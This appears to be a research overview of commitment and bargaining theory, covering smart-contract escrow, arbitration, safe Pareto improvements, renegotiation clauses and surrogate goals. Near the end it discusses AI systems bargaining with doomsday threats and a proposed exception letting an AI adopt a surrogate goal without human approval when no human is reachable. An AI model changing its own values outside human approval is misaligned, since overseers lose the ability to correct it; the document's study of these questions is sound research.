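Without outside commitments, the buyer does best by accepting the right file and disputing the wrong one, so the seller sends the right one. But suppose both can deploy further smart contracts, and the seller goes first. The seller commits to sending the right file only if the buyer is bound to dispute it, and the wrong file otherwise. If the buyer complies, it gets the file, loses its deposit and ends up with 20. If it refuses, it gets nothing, so it binds itself to dispute the right file.

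Three conditions make this possible. The buyer must be able to commit too, because otherwise the seller has to send the file before learning whether the buyer will dispute it. The buyer's gain from the sale must be larger than the deposit. Finally, the seller gets 60 either way, so it must be willing to harm the buyer for no profit.

Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari acknowledged that their analysis didn't cover malicious parties who would accept a loss to hurt someone, and suggested that larger deposits might help. A deposit of 50 would defeat this threat. But in the full version of their contract, a party can also send meaningless data, which can destroy both deposits and the payment. Landis and Schwartzbach found that this gives the seller a threat that works whatever the deposit size. The buyer's best protection is then to look for such commitments before paying. With deposits of 50, the buyer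 would lose 10 by complying, so it would not join. With deposits of 20, it would still gain 20 by joining, even though the seller had taken half its benefit.

Schwartzbach (2020), in *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce*, proposed the contract that passes the test. It covers physical goods and services, which a program cannot check for itself, so it relies on an arbiter:

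1. The buyer pays the price into the contract, and the seller delivers the goods.
2. The buyer accepts them, which releases the payment, or disputes the delivery and puts down a stake.
3. The seller gives up, in which case the buyer gets everything back, or contests the dispute with an equal stake.
4. If the seller contests it, the arbiter decides who is honest. The winner gets its own stake and the price. The loser gets nothing, and its stake pays the arbiter.

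The contract also needs a rule for when a party doesn't respond. If the buyer says nothing, it treats the goods as received, and if the seller ignores a dispute, it treats them as not delivered.

If the price is x, each stake is s and the arbiter is wrong with probability e, honest behaviour is the only equilibrium when

xe/(1 − e) < s < x(1 − e)/e.

Some stake satisfies this whenever the arbiter is right more than half the time. Suppose the price and the stakes are all 60 and the arbiter is wrong one time in ten. A seller that delivered the goods can expect to gain 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 60 = 48 from contesting a false dispute, so it will contest. A seller that didn't deliver can expect to lose 48 from contesting, so it gives up. The buyer has no reason to lie, and the parties rarely need the arbiter.

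The possibility of error also protects the buyer. A seller who forced the buyer to raise a false dispute would expect only 48, instead of the 60 it gets from an ordinary sale. In the contract for digital goods, the program always recognises the right file, so a false dispute costs the seller nothing. The seller's threat is also weaker under arbitration, because a buyer who receives nothing can turn to an arbiter who is usually right. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that the outcome is the same whichever party commits first.

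They also prove that a contract that is resilient when several parties can commit stays resilient when fewer can. But testing for resilience, like finding a leader's best contract, is quick only in simple cases, so designers may not know whether a large agreement is safe.

The resilience test also covers only the choices included in the game. In either contract, the seller could bind itself to deliver nothing unless the buyer made an extra payment of 39 outside the escrow. The buyer would gain 1 by paying and nothing by refusing. Adding this payment to the game would make even Schwartzbach's contract fail the test.

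### What the parties still fight over

The parties have to agree on a plan's contents before they can sign it. In the 100-unit example, the veto left every split between 60–40 and 40–60 open. If A can bind itself outside the device to sign only a 59–41 split, B will accept, because it could otherwise expect only 40. Sun and colleagues cite experiments in which one learning agent proposed contracts that gave it nearly all the gains from coordination. They expect real agents to compete to be the proposer.

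A can do even better by first making a commitment that changes what happens if B refuses. Suppose A binds itself to demand 70 whenever there is no joint plan. B now gets only 30 by refusing, and A has no reason to sign anything that gives it less than 70. The device could require its members to cancel earlier commitments, but some smart contracts can't be cancelled, and members may hide other commitments. Leskelä notes that even an agent whose design can be inspected may have secretly changed something in its surroundings beforehand.

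Unequal access causes a similar problem. *Conditional Recall* describes a buyer who would pay up to $12,000 for a carpet that the seller values at $2,000. The seller asks for $10,000 and the buyer offers $4,000. Each suspects the other may be too stubborn to ever give way, so a flexible party pretends to be stubborn and waits. In equilibrium, the delay wastes so much that each flexible party can expect to gain only $2,000.

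Now suppose that only the buyer can keep forgetting how long the talks have lasted. The seller can no longer build a reputation for stubbornness by waiting, and there is an equilibrium in which it accepts $4,000 immediately. The seller still gains $2,000 and the buyer gains $8,000, so the buyer gets everything saved by avoiding the delay.

The veto also protects only those whose signatures the plan needs. In Landis and Schwartzbach's auction, bidders who agreed to bid almost nothing left the auctioneer with no revenue. Sometimes the outsider deserves to lose, as when *Conditional Recall* imagines a mafia that kills some business owners so that the others will pay more. If only one owner forgets the killings, he gains nothing, because the mafia still has a reputation to maintain with the others. If all the owners forget together, in front of the mafia, its reputation becomes useless, and there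 is an equilibrium in which they pay very little. Acting jointly can therefore protect victims or help a cartel, depending on who is left out.

Finally, a party that expects to commit first may refuse to join, as with the waiting periods discussed above. Once A knows it can commit first and get 70, it will no longer sign a joint plan for 50–50, so such devices are easier to set up early.

If the parties wait too long, they may still find a plan that both will sign. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that B won't see A's demand for 70 in time and that the two will clash. A can then expect 56 units and B 24. Both would gain from agreeing to split the units 70–30, which removes the risk of conflict but leaves A with the advantage of being first.

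## Can conflict be made cheaper without changing who gets what?

Parties that can't agree on a division may still agree on what happens when their demands clash. Powell's two sides would both rather hold a harmless lottery than fight a war with the same odds. They could keep disagreeing about who deserves what, but commit to drawing lots whenever the disagreement would otherwise lead to war.

An arrangement like this can be a *safe Pareto improvement*, meaning a change to how parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced the idea with two imaginary countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, which both want a desert with oil. Each country appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert. If both commissions send an army, the countries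 fight a devastating war. Neither country can predict what the commissions will do, so neither can tell whether a particular division of the desert would be better for it than leaving the decision to them.

The countries can change the commissions' instructions instead. Each country forbids its commission to raise an army, so the commission can only send the country's leader to make the claim. Each country also makes its commission treat a clash between the leaders as if it were a war, perhaps by cutting the commissioners' pay by as much as a war would have. Aliceland's payoff comes first in each cell.

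| What the commissions choose | Countries' payoffs with armies | Countries' payoffs with leaders only | Payoffs the commissions act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| Only Aliceland demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same choice as before, so they should make the same demands, but a clash no longer does harm. Each country's new instructions must apply only if the other country gives matching ones. Otherwise, a country could send its army against an unarmed rival, which would give it 5 and the rival −5.

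In symbols, let Γ be the original game and Γˢ the changed one. Π(Γ) is the outcome that the representatives reach when they play Γ, and u gives the payoffs of the parties they represent. Then Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if

u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) with certainty,

where the inequality holds for every party. The countries don't have to know what Π is, but Oesterheld and Conitzer do make two assumptions about it. Representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does. They also play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs.

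### A clause for clashes

An AI system could apply the same idea by adding a clause to the program that bargains for it. In an example from DiGiovanni's 2026 research agenda, two AI systems, A and B, negotiate over the values of a successor. A demands a 50 per cent share for its own values, whatever B does. B demands 80 per cent and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. With these programs, A refuses and B triggers the device.

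Each system can replace its program with a *renegotiation program*, which works like this:

1. If the other program has no renegotiation clause, follow the original program.
2. If it has one, make the same demand as before.
3. If the demands clash, propose a milder outcome, here a struggle for control without doomsday devices.
4. If the other program proposes the same outcome, accept it. Otherwise, carry out the original plan.

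Suppose the whole prize is worth 100 units to each system and ruin means a loss of 100 for each. In the milder struggle, each has an even chance of winning the prize and loses 40 by fighting, so its expected gain is 50 − 40 = 10.

| | A demands | B demands | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one program lacks the clause | 50 | 80 | −100 | −100 |
| Both programs have the clause | 50 | 80 | 10 | 10 |

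Each side gains 110 units without lowering its demand or accepting the other's idea of fairness. They still fight, so the outcome is much worse than a peaceful division. They could avoid the losses from fighting by simulating the struggle and honouring the result.

### Giving a threat a harmless target

A *surrogate goal* does something similar for threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann first published it a year later. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* suggests that an agent start caring about something otherwise meaningless, to serve as a "honeypot" for threats.

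Suppose B threatens to burn down A's warehouse, which is worth 100 units to A, unless A's agent pays 30. The agent pays 60 per cent of the time. Otherwise B burns the warehouse, which costs B 5. A now builds a worthless shed and makes its agent care about it as much as the warehouse. Burning the shed would cost B only 4.

| B threatens | A's average loss | B's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| The warehouse | 58 | 16 |
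| The shed | 18 | 16.4 |

B gains slightly by threatening the shed, and A no longer loses anything valuable when the agent refuses to pay. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* adds that A doesn't have to work out how strong its bargaining position is, as it would when deciding whether to resist all threats.

B must believe that the agent really will pay as readily to save the shed. If B thinks the agent would pay only 57 per cent of the time, B will threaten the shed only if burning it costs less than about 2.6 units. A can compensate B for such doubts by making the shed cheaper to burn, but this slightly strengthens B's position. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) estimates the effect with the Nash bargaining solution. If carrying out a threat would cost the target T and the threatener C, and α measures how credible the threat is on a scale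 from 0 to 1, the target pays

α(T − C)/2.

For a fully credible threat to the warehouse, this is (100 − 5)/2 = 47.5 units. For the shed it is 48, and it would be 50 if burning the shed cost B nothing. A surrogate goal is therefore almost power-neutral when the two threats cost B nearly the same. But Baumann observes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the parties often won't know exactly how attractive each threat is. If A overestimates how attractive the shed is, B will threaten the warehouse instead. If A guards against this by making the shed very cheap to burn, it may have to pay more.

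### Would each side choose to take part?

A change that benefits everyone can still fail if someone expects to do better by refusing it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies when each party would want a renegotiation clause. In the paper's model, the parties simultaneously submit programs that can read each other. Everyone knows the payoffs, but the parties may be wrong about which programs the others will submit.

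In the example above, adding the clause can't hurt B, provided A's program doesn't treat B worse for having it. If A's program has no clause, or proposes a different milder outcome, B's program does what it would have done anyway. If A's program proposes the same outcome, B gets 10 instead of −100. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a party that is certain nobody will punish renegotiation always expects to do at least as well with some renegotiation program as without one. They also assume that a party adds the clause when it expects to do equally well either way.

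The two parties still have to propose the same milder outcome. A might prefer a lottery with even odds, while B prefers one that favours B. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the *safe Pareto improvement (SPI) selection problem*, and it could bring back the bargaining failure that the clause was supposed to soften.

DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by letting each program specify a set of outcomes it would accept. This set can depend on the other program's set. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks one of the best outcomes they share. Their example is two AI assistants arranging a meeting.

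| Time slot | Value to the first party | Value to the second party |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| No meeting | 0 | 0 |

If each assistant insists on its own party's favourite slot, there is no meeting. But each can safely add slot 3 to its set as a fallback. The other party gets only 1 from slot 3, the same as it would get by giving way completely, so adding it gives that party no reason to hold out. Each party can therefore secure at least 1.

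This floor is the *Pareto meet minimum*, the lowest payoff a party could receive in any efficient outcome. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a party whose program doesn't guarantee the floor would, by its own estimate, always do at least as well with a version that does. This result also requires that the other side not respond to the extra fallback by withdrawing outcomes the party would have preferred. They show that parties may still fail to agree on anything better than the floor.

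How much protection this gives depends on what the parties could agree to. If the only efficient divisions of 100 units are 50–50 and 20–80, A's floor is 20 and B's is 50. If they can divide the units in any way, one party might get everything, so the floor for both is zero, which is still much better than −100.

### When a softer landing encourages higher demands

In all these examples, the parties' demands stay fixed. But a party that knows a clash will be mild may demand more, as a driver with good insurance may take more risks.

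Suppose B can demand 50 or 80, and A will either insist on 50 or accept whatever B leaves. Demanding 50 guarantees B 50, so demanding 80 is worthwhile only if A is likely enough to yield.

| What B gets from a clash | B demands 80 if A's chance of yielding is above |
|---|---|
| −100 (ruin) | 83% |
| 10 (milder struggle) | 57% |
| 50 (B's floor when only 50–50 and 20–80 are possible) | 0% |

If A's chance of yielding is 70 per cent and a clash means ruin, B demands 50 and they always split the units evenly. If B knows that both programs will have the clause, it demands 80 instead. A's average then falls from 50 to 17, B's rises from 50 to 59, and they fight 30 per cent of the time. These changes happen because B responds to the clause by demanding more. If B still demanded 50, they would never clash and the clause would make no difference.

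The last row shows a risk in the fallback that DiGiovanni and colleagues constructed. If a clash gives B as much as conceding would, B has nothing to lose by making the higher demand. In the 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni acknowledges that one version of their program offers the fallback too freely, so the other side has little to lose by bargaining harder. A program could offer the fallback only to parties that don't bargain harder. DiGiovanni thinks this should solve the problem but has not yet confirmed this formally.

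To make such an offer, A's program must verify what B's program would have done in other circumstances, which may be difficult. B might also base its demand on something cruder than the details of A's program. For example, it could demand more from everyone who uses safe Pareto improvements.

The agenda proposes two conditions that would stop a party from exploiting the clause. *Participation independence* requires a party to make the same demand as it would if the other side didn't take part. Suppose B demands 80 from parties that have the clause and 50 from those that don't. A would then leave the clause out and take 50. If B instead demands 80 from everyone, it satisfies the condition, and A gains by adding the clause because leaving it out no longer lowers B's demand.

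But A is still worse off than if nobody had invented the clause, since B would then have demanded 50. *Foreknowledge independence* rules this out. It requires B to make the same demand it would have made had it known in advance that A wouldn't take part. B fails this test, since it demands 80 only because it expects the clause to soften a clash. If A turns out not to have the clause, B's higher demand can also lead to ruin.

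DiGiovanni leaves open whether parties need the stricter condition, foreknowledge independence, before they will join. In the model where everyone submits programs at the same time, participation independence and the assumptions about beliefs are enough. But a clause that meets only participation independence may not be power-neutral, as the example shows. Foreknowledge independence is also harder to check, because A can read B's program and still not know why B chose the demand. Oesterheld has raised a long-term version of the problem, in which a plan to give an AI system a surrogate goal in 20 years might change many of the planner's other decisions in the meantime.

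### Keeping the old incentives

Leaving the decision to someone for whom a clash is still as bad as before can prevent higher demands. Aliceland's commissioners lose as much from a clash between leaders as they would from a war, so they have no reason to become bolder. But this works only if the other country can verify what the commissioners care about. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, point out that such verification is probably impossible when people make the decisions in their minds.

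They propose a *token game*, which the original parties can play themselves. Each party secretly writes down a choice, and both then reveal what they wrote. The choices have no effect of their own, but the parties have agreed in advance what to do after each combination. A court or another observer can check afterwards whether they complied.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) extends this to parties that can also pay each other. In one example, two drivers play Chicken, but the second can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing. The second driver would never choose this independently, because swerving is always better for them. But conceding produces the largest total, so the drivers can include it in their joint plan and have the first driver pay the second a share of the 8 units.

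| What the drivers choose | Payoffs without the token game | Payoffs with it |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay on course | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first stays on course | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second stays on course | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. Both clashing and giving way now have better outcomes, so neither driver has a new reason to be aggressive. With or without the token game, staying on course is worthwhile only if the other driver's chance of swerving is above five in six. If the renegotiation clause had raised every payoff in this way, B would have had no new reason to demand 80.

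To achieve this, the drivers have to keep some of the destruction. When both choose to stay on course, they draw lots and crash five times out of twelve, because making every clash harmless would upset the balance between their options.

An outsider can help them avoid even these crashes. Suppose the drivers play ordinary Chicken with the old payoffs, which total 6 in every outcome except a crash. They sell an investor the right to collect 24 units if both choose to stay on course. If they do, they both swerve instead, receive 3 each and pay the investor 12 each. Each driver ends up with −9, as after a crash, but the investor receives the 24 units that a crash would have destroyed. If the investor expects each driver to choose to stay on course one time in six, the right is worth 24/36, or about 0.67 units. The drivers share this price in advance, which raises their average total from 5.33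 to 6.

The drivers must not make other commitments before the sale, or they could commit to being aggressive and sell the investor's right for more. The investor must have no influence over how the drivers play, and the drivers must not learn the price until afterwards. They also need enough money to pay, which is a strong assumption when the alternative is a war.

A safe Pareto improvement can still favour one side. If the first driver gets 6 instead of 5 when only the second swerves, Sauerberg and Oesterheld's best token game with payments but no investor raises the first driver's crash payoff from −9 to −6 and leaves the second driver's unchanged. In their tests on randomly generated games, payments made it much easier to find a safe Pareto improvement that kept the old incentives, but tended to make it harder for the parties to agree on which one to use, because payments can move gains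 from one side to the other.

### Committing in the right order

Oesterheld identified a gap in the original argument, which DiGiovanni's agenda summarises. Aliceland's new instructions are better than the default of letting the commission play as well as it can, but Aliceland might prefer a third instruction to both, such as ordering the commission to send the army whatever happens. If Aliceland expects Bobbesia to give way, it has little reason to adopt the new instructions just because they improve on the default.

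A renegotiation clause partly avoids this problem because a party can attach it to any strategy, including an order to send the army. Another possible answer is for an agent to decide in stages, first adopting a surrogate goal and only then considering other commitments.

The order matters in the warehouse example. If A sets its agent's policy when A already expects B to threaten only the shed, A has nothing to lose and can tell the agent never to pay. B then loses 4 units each time it burns the shed, so it has no reason to cooperate with the plan. If the agent first comes to care about the shed and then chooses its own policy, it will be as careful with the shed as it was with the warehouse.

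A party can therefore commit to a safe Pareto improvement too late, after it has fixed its demands. DiGiovanni also suspects it may be harder to give parties a reason to join when one of them has moved first. The results so far assume simultaneous commitments, although unpublished work suggests the main argument may not depend on this. A war could also break out before anyone has adopted the milder alternative.

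Other commitments can come too early. If B irrevocably binds itself to trigger the doomsday device after any refusal, it can't add a renegotiation clause later. Developers might cause a similar problem by accident. Suppose they forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, as a sensible precaution against misalignment. If a war then killed everyone who could approve a change, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't reach a human, and thinks this would add very little risk. The exception would have to be worded tightly enough that a system couldn't use it to change its values in other ways.

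DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but is not confident enough to rule out mistakes. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. It also warns that teaching models to avoid hasty commitments could go too far and delay the commitments that make safe Pareto improvements possible.
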